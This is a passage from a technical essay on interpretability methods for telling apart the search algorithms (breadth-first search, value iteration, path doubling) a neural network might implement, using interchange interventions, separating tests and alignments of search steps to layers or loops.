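If we copy the whole map, the comparison at S is between 4 and 3, and the move should change to B. This is a weak test because B is also the source's answer, so a network that kept only the finished answer in those activations would pass it. On a larger graph, we could start the source question from a different place than the base question. The map holds a distance for every place, so copying it should produce the right move from the base's start, which will often differ from the source's answer. Passing that test would rule out a stored answer, but it wouldn't show that the activations contain a separate entry for each place.

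Copying only A's entry tests this directly. A now has 4 and B still has 3, so the move should again change to B. Copying any other single entry should leave the move at A. The entry for C matters while the search is running, but once the map is complete, the choice at S depends only on A and B. These predictions of no change are useful because copying a part that really contained the answer would change the move.

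They also inflate the score. Of the seven single-entry swaps for this pair of inputs, only one should change the move. A network that ignored the supposed map would keep answering A and be right on the other six, an IIA of 86%. Separate scores for the swaps that should change the answer and those that shouldn't are therefore much more informative.

Even if swapping A's entry succeeds, the network might store only whether A is close enough to be the better choice, not A's distance. To test whether it stores a distance, we could take A's entry from one source and B's from another. With A at 4 and B at 5, the network should choose A again, although 4 was too high when B was at 3.

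The best-known edits of a map-like search state in a trained network changed several entries at once. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each layer of the agent has a vector of activations for each square of the board. Probes could read from these vectors whether the agent would later step onto a square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. The vectors therefore contain a map of intended moves instead of distances, but the same questions about entries arise.

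Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

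So the plan map influences what the agent does, but the experiment gives less evidence about the rule that updates the map. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, which overrides whatever the network would have written in those squares next. They show examples in which the plan on other squares also changed to fit the new route, which is closer to a test of the update rule. But an interchange test of the algorithm would copy an entry once, from another run, and then check whether the following maps develop as the algorithm predicts.

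### Copying the frontier and the labels

With breadth-first search, we also have to choose what to copy, because its state has two components, the frontier and the labels. Suppose we stop both runs after the second step. In the base run, the frontier is A and D, and the labelled places are G, C, E, A and D. In the source run, the frontier is only D, and the labelled places are G, E and D. We can copy the source run's frontier, its labels or both into the base run, then let the search continue on the base graph.

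The prediction depends on how the algorithm chooses its move. The model above compares the labels of A and B. Many programs instead record the place from which the search reached S and return it. The two methods give the same answer in ordinary runs on this graph.

| Copied after the second step | Label that S receives | Move by lowest label | Move by record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | A | A |
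| Frontier and labels | 4 | B | B |
| Frontier only | 4 | A | B |
| Labels only | 3 | B | A |

If we copy only the frontier, A keeps its label of 2, but the search never expands it and reaches S one step late, through B. The model that compares labels still answers A, so checking only the move would miss the effect. The model that keeps records answers B. If we copy only the labels, A is in the frontier without a label. The search still reaches S from A on time, but comparing labels now gives B.

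Copying both components together should have the same result under either method, so it is the safer test of the general claim that this part of the network holds the search state. It can't show that the network keeps a frontier, since a network with only a distance map could pass. Copying them separately can provide evidence for a frontier, but only if the researcher chooses one method beforehand, because otherwise almost any result will fit one of the two.

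The result of copying only the labels also depends on the labelling rule. The model above labels each newly reached place with the number of the current step, so S gets a 3. Another common rule adds one to the label of the place from which the search came. That rule can't compute a label for S, because A's label is blank.

In the network, the copied activations may also contain information about the roads in the source graph, as well as the search state. If so, the rest of the run would partly follow the wrong roads. With both components copied, it would still reach S through B and answer B, as if the roads had stayed the same. Only A's label would differ, because it should stay blank on the base graph but would become 4 on the source graph.

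### States that the search could never reach

Most of these swaps produce states that breadth-first search or value iteration would never reach. If A is set to 4 and C stays at 1, the finished map is inconsistent, because the road from A to C means A's distance can be at most 2. The entry for S is also wrong, since its better neighbour now has a distance of 3. Copying the whole source map leaves only one contradiction, at C, which has a distance of 3 although it is next to the goal. A place in the frontier without a label is even stranger, because no graph could produce it.

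One response is to use only sources with the same graph and a different goal. If the goal is E, the distances are 1 from D, 2 from B and 3 from S, and no path leads from A to E. Copying the entire distance map produces a state that does occur on the base graph, and the move should be B. But these tests never vary one entry while the others stay the same, so they can't show that the entries are separate.

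Keeping the graph the same also makes it easier to match activations between the two runs. If a source has more nodes, or a transformer reads its edges in a different order, an activation may have no obvious counterpart. When He and colleagues looked for the connections that mattered in their network, they avoided this problem by using altered inputs that had the same nodes and edges as the originals and differed only in the starting values and edge weights. But matching activations one to one doesn't make the copied values consistent with the base input. If the road C–G in our example costs 3 instead of 1, the finished map is identical to the source map in the table, and it contradicts the base costs just as it contradicted the base roads.

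The formal definition also covers contradictory states. Each part's activations must come from some real input, but different parts may take theirs from different inputs, as when Geiger and colleagues tested every combination on their handmade network. The algorithm's rules still determine the next step if they cover the combination. But a network has learned only from states that do occur, where the entries are redundant, and it may rely on that redundancy, for instance by choosing between A and B partly from the distances of C and D. It would then fail when we changed A's distance alone, even if it followed value iteration exactly on every real input. Such a failure refutes the claim that the network implements the update rules for all combinations of values, but not the narrower claim that it follows them on states the search can reach.

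A successful intervention can also mislead if it creates activations that real inputs never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including distributed alignment search, often do this. In their simplest case, a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r. Copying the first from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre. They prove that swapping single coordinates enough times will produce a point outside any region except a box aligned with the axes, where every combination of values occurs. The entries of a value map don't form such a box, because the roads constrain which values can occur together.

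Grant and colleagues think that leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a new combination with the same sign doesn't affect what they compute. In our example, a contradiction at C doesn't undermine the claim that the network chooses its move by comparing the finished entries for A and B, as long as nothing after that point uses C. But it could matter a great deal to a claim about the next sweep.

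They also built a small circuit in which the intervention appears to work for the wrong reason. They added the average difference between two classes to activations from one class, and the output switched to the other class as intended. But in one of the two cases, the switch depended on a unit that is inactive on every real input. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit gave the intended output in some contexts and an unrelated third output in others. Like the Sokoban edits, these edits add a vector instead of copying a value, but a swap that pushes activations outside their natural range carries the same risk.

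Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move the activations and repeating the interventions in different contexts. They also trained alignments to keep the altered activations close to natural ones, using the average of the activations from real inputs with the same variable values as the altered state. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. For search, this training would work when the copied map belongs to another goal on the same graph, since real inputs with that map exist. There are no real inputs to average if the map gives A a distance of 4 and C a distance of 1 on a graph with a road from A to C.

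## Which tests separate search algorithms that give the same answers?

Copying a finished distance map into a run should have the same effect on the move whether breadth-first search or value iteration produced the map. A test can favour one of the two algorithms only if they predict different outputs for it. We call an input or intervention that meets this condition a separating test, and we call algorithms that fit every test so far rival algorithms.

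### Why readouts don't separate breadth-first search from value iteration

Value iteration produces the same labels as breadth-first search run backwards from G if every move is deterministic and adds 1 to the distance, and if value iteration starts with infinity everywhere except at G. The labels match because, after k steps, both algorithms have assigned the true distance to every place within k moves of G and no finite value anywhere else.

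We can prove this one step at a time. It is true at step 0, when only G has a label. Suppose it is true after k steps. A place at distance k + 1 has a road to some place at distance k and no road to anywhere nearer. Breadth-first search finds that neighbour in the frontier and writes k + 1, while value iteration takes the smallest neighbouring entry, which is k, and adds 1. Places farther away have only blank or infinite neighbours, so neither algorithm changes them. Breadth-first search also leaves places already reached unchanged, while value iteration recomputes their entries and gets the same numbers, because the neighbours they depend on still have the right values.

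Soibelman and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of argument in *CayleyPy RL* to show that distances solve the Bellman equation, and they note that breadth-first search finds shortest paths in this way.

Even perfect probe readings of every label, at every step and on every unit-cost graph, would therefore be consistent with both algorithms. Reading out a frontier wouldn't distinguish them either, because the frontier consists of the places whose entries have just become finite.

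Readouts can still rule out some starting values, such as all zeros. Starting values also affect how long value iteration takes when roads differ in length. Suppose roads of length 1 join X and Y in both directions, and the only way to G is a road of length 100 from X. The values for X and Y are correct after two sweeps if they start at infinity, but if they start at zero, they rise by 1 per sweep and take about a hundred sweeps to become correct. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016) notes that starting below the true distances generally works less well.

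The two algorithms also differ in what they do with entries they have already written. Value iteration goes over the entire state space repeatedly, as LaValle (2020) explains in *Dijkstra Revisited*. Dijkstra's algorithm, which extends breadth-first search to unequal costs, goes through it once and keeps track of the states whose values could still change. On a unit-cost graph, recomputing an old entry never changes it in an ordinary run, so to detect the recomputation we need a case where an old entry should change.

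### Edge weights

Raising the weight of the road C–G from 1 to 3 gives one such case. The path through A now has a total weight of 5 and the path through B still has 4, so the right move from S is B. Breadth-first search counts moves, so it still labels A with 2 and B with 3, and its answer is A. In value iteration, A has 4 and B has 3 after the third sweep, so the answer is B. The entry for S becomes 5 in that sweep, because only the path through A has reached S, and drops to 4 in the next. Breadth-first search never lowers a label.

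This test uses only the network's output, but the network must take costs as input and have learned to use them. A network trained on maps without costs might run value iteration with "add 1" built into its weights, so we couldn't infer from its failure on a weighted map which algorithm it runs. Replacing the road of cost 3 with three roads of cost 1 doesn't solve this problem, because both algorithms then give the answer B.

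A network could also answer correctly on the weighted map without running value iteration. Bertsekas distinguishes label-setting methods, in which each node enters the candidate list once, from label-correcting methods, in which a node can enter several times. LaValle describes a label-correcting search that puts a state back in the queue whenever it finds a route to it with lower total weight. This search finds the correct answer on the weighted map without recomputing the whole value map.

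### Changing the state after the first step

Now let all roads have length 1 again. The source map has a road D–G in place of C–G. After one step on the source map, D and E have the label 1 and C has none. We copy this whole search state, including the frontier, into the base run after its first step. Both algorithms then continue on the base map, where the road from C leads to G and D has only its road to E. A dash stands for a blank or infinity.

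| Algorithm and step | S | A | B | C | D | E | G | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both, after the copy at step 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Breadth-first search, step 2 | – | – | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Breadth-first search, step 3 | 3 | – | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Value iteration, sweep 2 | – | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Value iteration, sweep 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

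In breadth-first search, G has already left the frontier, so C and A stay blank and the move is B. Value iteration recomputes C from G in the next sweep and corrects D from 1 to 2. After the third sweep, A has 2, B has 3, and the move is A.

The prediction depends on when the network reads off its answer. After the second sweep, value iteration's estimate is 2 at B and still infinity at A, so it too would choose B. Experimenters therefore have to decide beforehand how many sweeps should follow the copy.

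The label-correcting search with a queue behaves like breadth-first search here, because G is no longer in its queue and nothing puts it back. Bellman-Ford does repair C, but the version given earlier keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so it never raises D from 1 to 2. A and B then tie at 2, and the alphabetical rule picks A.

A third test separates Bellman-Ford from value iteration. On a map with an extra road B–G, B has a 1 after the first step. If we copy only this entry into the base run, and add B to the frontier or queue where there is one, every method that keeps low values leaves the 1 in place and chooses B. Value iteration overwrites it, first with infinity and then with 3, and chooses A. The moves in the three tests are different for each of the four algorithms:

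| Algorithm | Road C–G costs 3 | State copied from the map with D–G | B's entry copied from the map with B–G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | A | B | B |
| Label-correcting search with a queue | B | B | B |
| Bellman-Ford | B | A | B |
| Value iteration | B | A | A |

### Searches that start elsewhere or take longer steps

Similar tests can show where a search begins and how far it gets in one step. Bidirectional search expands from both the start and the goal until the two sides meet. Path doubling stores the length of the shortest path found so far between every pair of places and joins these paths end to end at each step, so the longest path it can find doubles each time. This is much like the merging of sets that Saparov and colleagues found in their transformer. Suppose the map also gives each place a position, and A lies closer to G than B does. A network using a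 distance heuristic could then skip the search and move to whichever neighbour lies closest to the goal.

Forward search, backward search, bidirectional search, path doubling and this heuristic all answer A on the unaltered map. The three searches are breadth-first and never revisit a place. Path doubling chooses its move by comparing the distances from A and B to G. In the first three tests, we copy the search state after the first step, which for bidirectional search means one step from each end. In the last test, we change the input instead.

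| Test | Forward | Backward | Bidirectional | Path doubling | Distance heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the state from a map with D–G in place of C–G | A | B | B | B | A |
| Copy the state from a map without S–A | B | A | B | A | A |
| Copy the state from a map without A–C | A | A | A | B | A |
| Move A so that B lies closer to G | A | A | A | A | B |

The first source map differs from the base near the goal. After one step, a forward search has reached only A and B, so its state is the same on both maps and the copy has no effect. The second source differs near the start, which a backward search has not reached after one step, so the copy has no effect on that search. The third source lacks the road A–C, which is too far from either end for the breadth-first searches to have used after one step. Path doubling has already joined A–C to C–G on the base map by then,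 but its table for the third source has no path from A to the goal.

The third test can mislead if the copied activations also contain the source map's roads, because a backward search would then lose the road A–C and answer B.

The distance heuristic is easier to detect because changing the positions or the roads in the input is enough to reveal it. Researchers can also build training data on which such shortcuts fail, as Saparov and colleagues did.

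### Swaps that should change nothing

The heuristic has an A in each of the first three rows because it keeps no search state, so copying one does nothing. Any inert part of a network, meaning one whose activations don't affect the output, would give the same answers. As with the single-entry swaps of the value map, an inert part passes every test for which the algorithm predicts no change, so those tests can't show that the network uses the part.

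This affects the test that separated value iteration from breadth-first search. Value iteration predicted A, which was also the answer before the swap. If the network answers A, it may have repaired the value map, or the activations we copied may have no effect. To find out which, we can copy the source state after the second step instead and read the move after the third. Value iteration then has one sweep left, enough to repair C but not A, so it should choose B. Breadth-first search should also choose B. If the network answers A after the early copy and B after the late one, the results fit value iteration. Two Bs fit breadth-first search, and two As suggest that the copied activations have no effect.

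Geiger and colleagues (2021) called a pair of inputs successful if the swap has the predicted result, and impactful if the swap changes the algorithm's output. They tested a BERT model that judged the relation between two sentences containing several quantifiers and negations. They ran all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest subset in which every swap succeeded and at least one pair was impactful. That requirement is weak, since a subset of 100 examples has 9,900 ordered pairs of different examples and only one has to be impactful. When they compared locations in the network for one variable, the relation between the object phrases, they instead calculated success rates only from swaps that changed the output. Only a few locations then seemed to matter, although probes could read the relation from nearly all the locations.

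Another option is to exclude uninformative pairs from the start. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) describes experiments in which the predicted output after a swap always differed from the original output. For example, activations from a prompt with the labels "true" and "false" replaced those in a prompt with the labels "cat" and "dog".

But without any swaps that should have no effect, there would be no evidence that a part holds only one variable. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes both swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not, and scores them separately. Suppose a part of a language model is supposed to hold the continent of a city. Copying it from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the model's answer about the continent from Europe to Asia, but its answer about the language should stay French.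 The overall score is the average of the two scores. A part that has no effect on the answers would get 0% on the first kind of swap and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%.

A swap can't separate two algorithms if it should change the answer in the same way under both. The late copy should change the move to B under both breadth-first search and value iteration, so it can only show that the part matters. Telling the algorithms apart requires a swap that should give different results under the two, and one of those results may well be no change.

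### Choosing interventions on which the candidates disagree

So far we have found separating tests by hand. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing them, called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), and proves a limit on what anyone can conclude without interventions.

Suppose two candidate algorithms fit all possible observations equally well but disagree on 40% of interventions. Someone who only observes gets the same data whichever candidate is true, so they have no basis for making different predictions in the two cases. A single prediction can't match both candidates where they disagree, so the error rates against the two add up to at least 40%, and at least one of them is 20% or higher. More data of the same kind doesn't lower these bounds. For breadth-first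 search and value iteration on unit-cost graphs, the argument holds even if the observations include perfect readouts of every intermediate label.

ISS starts with all the candidates that fit the observations. The researcher limits the size of each intervention, measured by how far it departs from the original input. By default, the procedure picks the smallest intervention on which at least two remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates. Several may remain, but if the true model was among the candidates at the start, they all agree with it on every allowed intervention.

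In the table with five columns, for example, an answer of B to the first swap rules out forward search and the heuristic. If the network also answers B to the second swap, only bidirectional search remains. If it answers A to the second, the third swap decides between backward search and path doubling. No procedure can guarantee to identify the algorithm in two tests, because two answers of A or B have only four possible combinations and there are five candidates.

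Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on image classifiers rather than search networks. Each image contained three handwritten digits in colours between green and red. The first digit determined which of the other two counted, and the network had to classify that digit as at least 5 or below 5. In the observed images, higher digits were always reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When one digit was recoloured or exchanged, their answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases.

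The main experiment used networks with one internal unit per digit, so there was no need to find an alignment. When only small colour changes were allowed, ISS needed an average of 13.6 of about 212 possible interventions per image. Picking interventions at random until the same stopping condition held took more than eight times as many. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the final certificate in 1,728 runs of the procedure by running every allowed intervention, and it was correct whenever the true model was among the candidates.

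The guarantee fails if the true model isn't among the candidates, and the procedure may not reveal the failure. Suppose a network runs value iteration backwards from G, an algorithm missing from the five-column table. The network repairs the state after the first swap and answers A, so forward search and the heuristic remain. The second swap doesn't affect the network, so it answers A again, which eliminates forward search. Only the heuristic is left, and the procedure stops with the wrong conclusion. Moving A away from G would expose the mistake, but the procedure doesn't run that test because there are no longer two candidates that disagree about its result.

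Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with this kind of problem. The unit that supposedly held the first digit was inert, and the network read that digit through a separate route. Every candidate predicted that changing the unit could redirect the network to the other digit, so there was no reason for ISS to test it. When the allowed interventions included setting this unit directly and the cost limit was doubled, 97% of runs ended with a certificate whose guarantee did not hold.

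They then tried up to twenty random interventions that ISS hadn't used and compared the results with the surviving candidates' predictions. This refuted 69% of the void certificates, and 93% in a simpler version with only pure red and green digits. The number of checks needed depends on how often the certified model is wrong. If it is wrong on a share ρ of interventions, about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks will catch it with probability 1 − β. For example, about sixty checks give a 95% chance of catching a model that is wrong on 5% of interventions.

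Finding separating tests can also be hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any separating intervention exists below a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting how many variables an intervention may change makes it possible to check every allowed intervention in a reasonable time, but some differences appear only when several variables change together. In one of their constructions, two candidates agree on every intervention that changes fewer than r variables but disagree on one that changes r, and r can be arbitrarily large. Tests that copy one entry of a value map at a time could miss such a difference.

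## How are the steps of a search matched to layers or recurrent timesteps?

Several of the tests above take the search state after the first step of one run and copy it into another run. To run these tests on a network, we have to know which layer or timestep holds that state. The alignment must therefore assign the algorithm's variables at each step to a part of the network, so a claim that the network runs the algorithm includes a claim about when each step happens.

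Leaving the timing open gives researchers too much freedom. There are 220 ways to assign three steps, in order, to three of twelve layers. Someone who tries every assignment and reports the best score is more likely to find a match by luck than someone who chose one assignment in advance. If each of the seven places on the map can have its own timing, there are more than 10^16 possible combinations.

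### Possible matchings

The simplest matching puts step k of the search in layer k, perhaps after a few layers that read the input. Researchers often build graph networks this way when training them to execute a known algorithm.

A step can also take several layers. One layer might collect the neighbours' values and the next might take the smallest and add one, so that only every second layer holds a finished value map. One layer can instead cover several steps. If each layer performs two sweeps, the value map after the first sweep has no location between layers, so the causal model has to leave it out and use the rule "update twice".

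*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) measured the timing of steps in looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Each prompt listed the links of a sixteen-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of hops from a start. The task is easier than search because there is never a choice of moves, but the correct node after each hop is known. Probes showed when each node became readable. On eight-hop questions, two of three models with sixteen loops advanced about one hop per loop. Models with eight loops did roughly the same, although the first hop took about two loops and they later made two hops in one loop. Models with four loops, each through a larger block, made several hops per loop.

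By contrast, in an ordinary 32-layer transformer without shared weights, the probes found nothing beyond the start node in the first 25 layers on four-hop questions. They then found all the intermediate nodes and the answer between layers 26 and 30. The model may have made the whole walk in those layers, but the probes read only the position just before the answer, so they would have missed any earlier computation at the positions of the links.

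The number of loops used in training can determine how many positions a looped transformer solves per loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, gave looped transformers a list of permutations and asked for the running product at every position. For permutations of four items, models trained with one loop per position solved one position per loop. Those trained with half as many loops solved two per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many solved about four.

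The number of steps per loop can vary even within one model. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) examined a graph-walk model in which the answer read off after each loop advanced mainly one node at a time on some walks and two at a time on others.

Search speed can also differ between parts of one graph, which can affect the answer. On the map with seven places, suppose a backward search from G covers two steps per layer along E, D and B, but only one along C and A. It reaches S from B after two layers and labels it 4. In the third layer it reaches S from A, and value iteration corrects the label to 3. Breadth-first search never changes a label, so it wrongly returns B if its answer is the place from which it first reached S. Copying "the state after step 2" in such a network would mean taking D's activations from the first layer and A's from the second.

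### How far a search gets in k steps

After k steps, breadth-first search from one end has reached every place within distance k. Path doubling gets further because it joins known paths end to end. If D(u, w) is its current entry for the path from u to w, the table starts with the single roads and with D(u, u) = 0, and the rule is

D_new(u, w) = the smallest, over all places v, of [D_old(u, v) + D_old(v, w)].

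Any path of up to 2^(k+1) moves splits into two halves of at most 2^k moves each, so if the table already contains the shortest paths of up to 2^k moves, the next step finds those of up to 2^(k+1). This requires a larger table, with 49 entries instead of 7 on our map.

With eight layers and one step per layer, a search from one end can solve paths of up to 8 moves, and path doubling can solve paths of up to 256. If each step takes two layers, the limits are 4 and 16. Success on paths longer than the number of layers therefore rules out a one-ended search with one step per layer, but it doesn't establish doubling, because the network might take several ordinary steps per layer. To distinguish these, we can see how the number of loops needed grows with the length of the path:

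| Path length | One step per loop | Four steps per loop | Path doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 6 |

At length 16 the last two columns agree, so testing only that length could not show which is right. Zhang and colleagues classify their models by this kind of growth. For each input length, they record the first loop after which the answers stop changing. That number grows in proportion to the length for step-by-step methods, grows with the logarithm of the length for doubling, and stays constant for a model that uses a shortcut.

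With attention, the distance a search covers can triple at each layer rather than double. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that decides which vertices of an undirected graph are connected. Suppose each vertex stores the set of vertices within distance r. One attention layer can match two vertices whose sets overlap, which can be up to 2r apart, and copy one vertex's set to the other. The copied set reaches another r, so the range becomes 3r, and L layers can cover a distance of 3^L. The paper proves that no network of this type with non-negative weights is correct on every graph beyond that distance. Its trained models with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs within distances of 9 and 27, respectively.

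A trained network may not reach the limit of its algorithm. The transformer that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps merges sets of reachable vertices. It handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 steps but none longer, although its six layers would have allowed more if it had always merged the largest sets available. Failure on a longer path is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't using a doubling algorithm.

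### Why one pass allows only a bounded search

However steps are matched to layers, the number of layers limits how many steps a feedforward network can complete in one pass. Transformers spread information faster than message-passing networks, but Sesodia and colleagues cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a fixed-depth transformer still cannot decide connectivity on graphs of every size, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough. A claim that a fixed-depth network runs breadth-first search in one pass should therefore state a bound, such as "up to distance 8".

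A network can search further by writing down intermediate steps and reading them in later passes. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, analyse a transformer that runs depth-first search this way, following one branch until it runs out of unvisited vertices and then backing up. The prompt lists the graph's one-way edges, the target and the start. The model writes one vertex per pass, and each vertex is added to the input for later passes.

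Their construction needs two layers. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that the token for the end of an edge also holds its beginning, and each vertex in the written trace also holds the one before it. The second layer has two attention heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that leave the current vertex, gives a high score to the vertices they lead to, and cancels the score of any that already appear in the trace.
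- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current vertex. Completed trips to a child and back cancel out, which leaves a lower score on the vertex from which the search first arrived.

The model then outputs the vertex with the highest score, which is an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise the parent. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer would be much less efficient. On dense graphs with N vertices, the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least as fast as N², compared with N log N for each layer of the two-layer model.

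In this construction, each step of the search corresponds to a vertex the model writes, not to a layer. The text stores the visited vertices and the path for backtracking, so the same two layers can be reused for as many moves as the search takes. A researcher who looked for successive depth-first steps in successive layers of a single pass would not find them.

Extra layers let the model look ahead before each move. For k ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer transformer with a horizon of

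L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

In a model with k layers, the first layer prepares records of the edges, and the second stores which vertices lie within one step of each end of an edge. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that range, and the last layer chooses the move. The horizon L is therefore 2 for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. The model takes the first unvisited child, in a fixed order, that can reach the target in at most L − 1 moves. If no child can, the model follows the ordinary depth-first rule.

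This doesn't guarantee a shortest path, and more look-ahead can lead to a worse choice. On our map, G is two moves from A and three from B. Suppose the fixed order puts B first. With four layers, the model tests for a distance of at most two, so only A qualifies and the model moves there. With five layers, the limit is four, so both qualify and the model takes the longer path through B.

The look-ahead result shows that some choice of weights can carry out the method. It assumes that every token can attend to every other, that the width grows in proportion to the number of vertices, and that the input includes suitable position markers. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training finds the algorithm covers only the two-layer model, in which they fix the first layer and much of the second and train only the matrices that determine where its two heads attend. The training data consist of one graph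 pattern under every relabelling of its vertices, and the weights start from a specially chosen symmetric state. Under these conditions, the trained model generalises to all graphs with the same number of vertices. The theory doesn't establish whether an ordinarily trained, deeper transformer uses the look-ahead method.

### Moving a state to a different step

If a network repeats one update rule, we should be able to replace its state after step j with its state after step k and predict what follows. For example, if we replace the value map from the first sweep with the one from the second, the next sweep should produce the third map, one sweep early.

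For breadth-first search, the same shift can distinguish the two labelling rules described earlier. In a backward search on our map, S and B are next to be labelled after step 2. If we insert that state after step 1, the rule that uses the step number labels them 2, while the rule that adds one to the neighbour's label still labels them 3.

The result also depends on what makes the network stop. Suppose a looped network must make six hops around a cycle, starting at node 0, and makes one hop in each of six loops. The nodes are numbered in order. We copy the state after hop 4 into the run after hop 2, when four loops remain. A network that uses all four ends at node 8. A network whose state includes the number of hops left, and which stops hopping when that number reaches zero, ends at node 6. If the later loops work only on the states they normally receive, the network might end at neither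 node.

Sesodia and colleagues took activations from a run on the same cycle with a different starting node and inserted them after the same loop, without a shift. On six-hop questions, two of three models always gave the source run's answer if the copy came after the second loop, and the third did so if it came after the sixth. This shows that the copied activations affect the answer, but the result would be the same whether they held the node reached so far, the starting node or the finished answer.

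A stricter test used a source with the same start but a different cycle. If the activations hold only the node reached so far, the model should continue from that node along the base cycle. The predicted answer appeared more often than chance in only one of five models, where it appeared in at most 19% of cases, against a chance level of about 6%. The activations may also have carried information about the source's links, so this result doesn't refute a hop-by-hop algorithm, but it leaves much less support for one than the probe readings suggest.

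### Adding and removing loops

Changing the number of loops tests a proposed algorithm without copying activations between runs. If the network searches one step per loop, removing a loop should shorten the longest path it can solve by one step. If it uses path doubling, removing a loop should halve that length. If it runs value iteration, extra loops after convergence should change nothing.

Zhang and colleagues found that extra loops first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Their models for permutations of four items, trained with about eight loops for lists of length 32, got 69% of positions right with eight loops, 97% with sixteen and 78% with 48. The improvement is consistent with an algorithm that had not finished after eight loops, but an exact implementation would have kept its finished answers during the later loops.

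Removing a loop is informative only while the network is still computing its answer. Zhang and colleagues skipped single loops in 50 other models, and every example the models had solved stayed correct. The models had already reached an answer with loops left over, so this result doesn't show how they reached it.

Improvement with extra thinking steps does not by itself show that a network is running a search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024), six extra steps raised a Sokoban agent's success rate by 4.7%, but the need for extra steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, expanded.

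### One alignment map for every step

Shared weights make a stronger argument for a loop possible. Let F be one pass through the shared layers, U one step of the algorithm, and τ the translation from activations to search states. Suppose the same τ, with the same alignment map, satisfies

τ(F(h)) = U(τ(h))

for all activations h that can occur, including those after earlier passes. Then each further pass performs one further step, and the match holds for any number of passes. In a network with separate weights, we would need to check this for every layer, and the checks would tell us nothing about what an additional layer would do.

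To test whether the steps encode the search state in the same way, researchers can fit an alignment map at one step and use it for swaps at the others. If the swaps fail in a looped network, that is evidence against a common search state that the same rule updates each time. Failure is weaker evidence against the algorithm in a feedforward network, because each layer has its own weights and could run the same algorithm on a differently encoded state. But fitting a new map for every layer gives researchers more chances to find a match.

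Sesodia and colleagues similarly used the model's own output layer as a readout after every loop. In one eight-loop model, the readout after loop t gave the node for hop t on the later hops, with probability rising from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. In the other eight-loop models, it gave only the final answer, although separately fitted probes could read the intermediate nodes in most of them. A single map fitted to all the loops together might still have read those nodes.

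Shared weights alone don't show that every loop performs the same step. Wu and colleagues froze a looped model's weights and trained a small linear layer to alter the activations before one additional loop. One version of this layer made the loop advance one hop in 99.6% of cases on new graphs, and another made it advance two hops in 98.2%. The linear layer treated each token separately, so it couldn't follow a link by itself. The shared layers could thus make either move, depending on the activations they received, so a causal model of such a network needs a variable for the number of hops in each loop.

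A model can solve the task without shared weights. Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer model with separate weights learned it in four of five training runs at one learning rate, but never at a higher rate. At that higher rate, their looped model with eight loops learned it in all five runs.

Small errors matter more when a network repeats a step many times. If each loop performs the update correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, about 61% of runs will complete fifty loops without a mistake. So a high IIA for a single step is not enough to support a claim about a long search.

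## What do networks trained to execute a known graph algorithm show?

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out textbook algorithms, so we know which algorithm to test for, whereas with most networks we have to guess. Many of them also train the network to output the algorithm's intermediate states, so we know which variables to look for and when each should appear. If even these networks do something else, we should be more cautious about networks trained without a particular algorithm in mind.

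### Training on intermediate states

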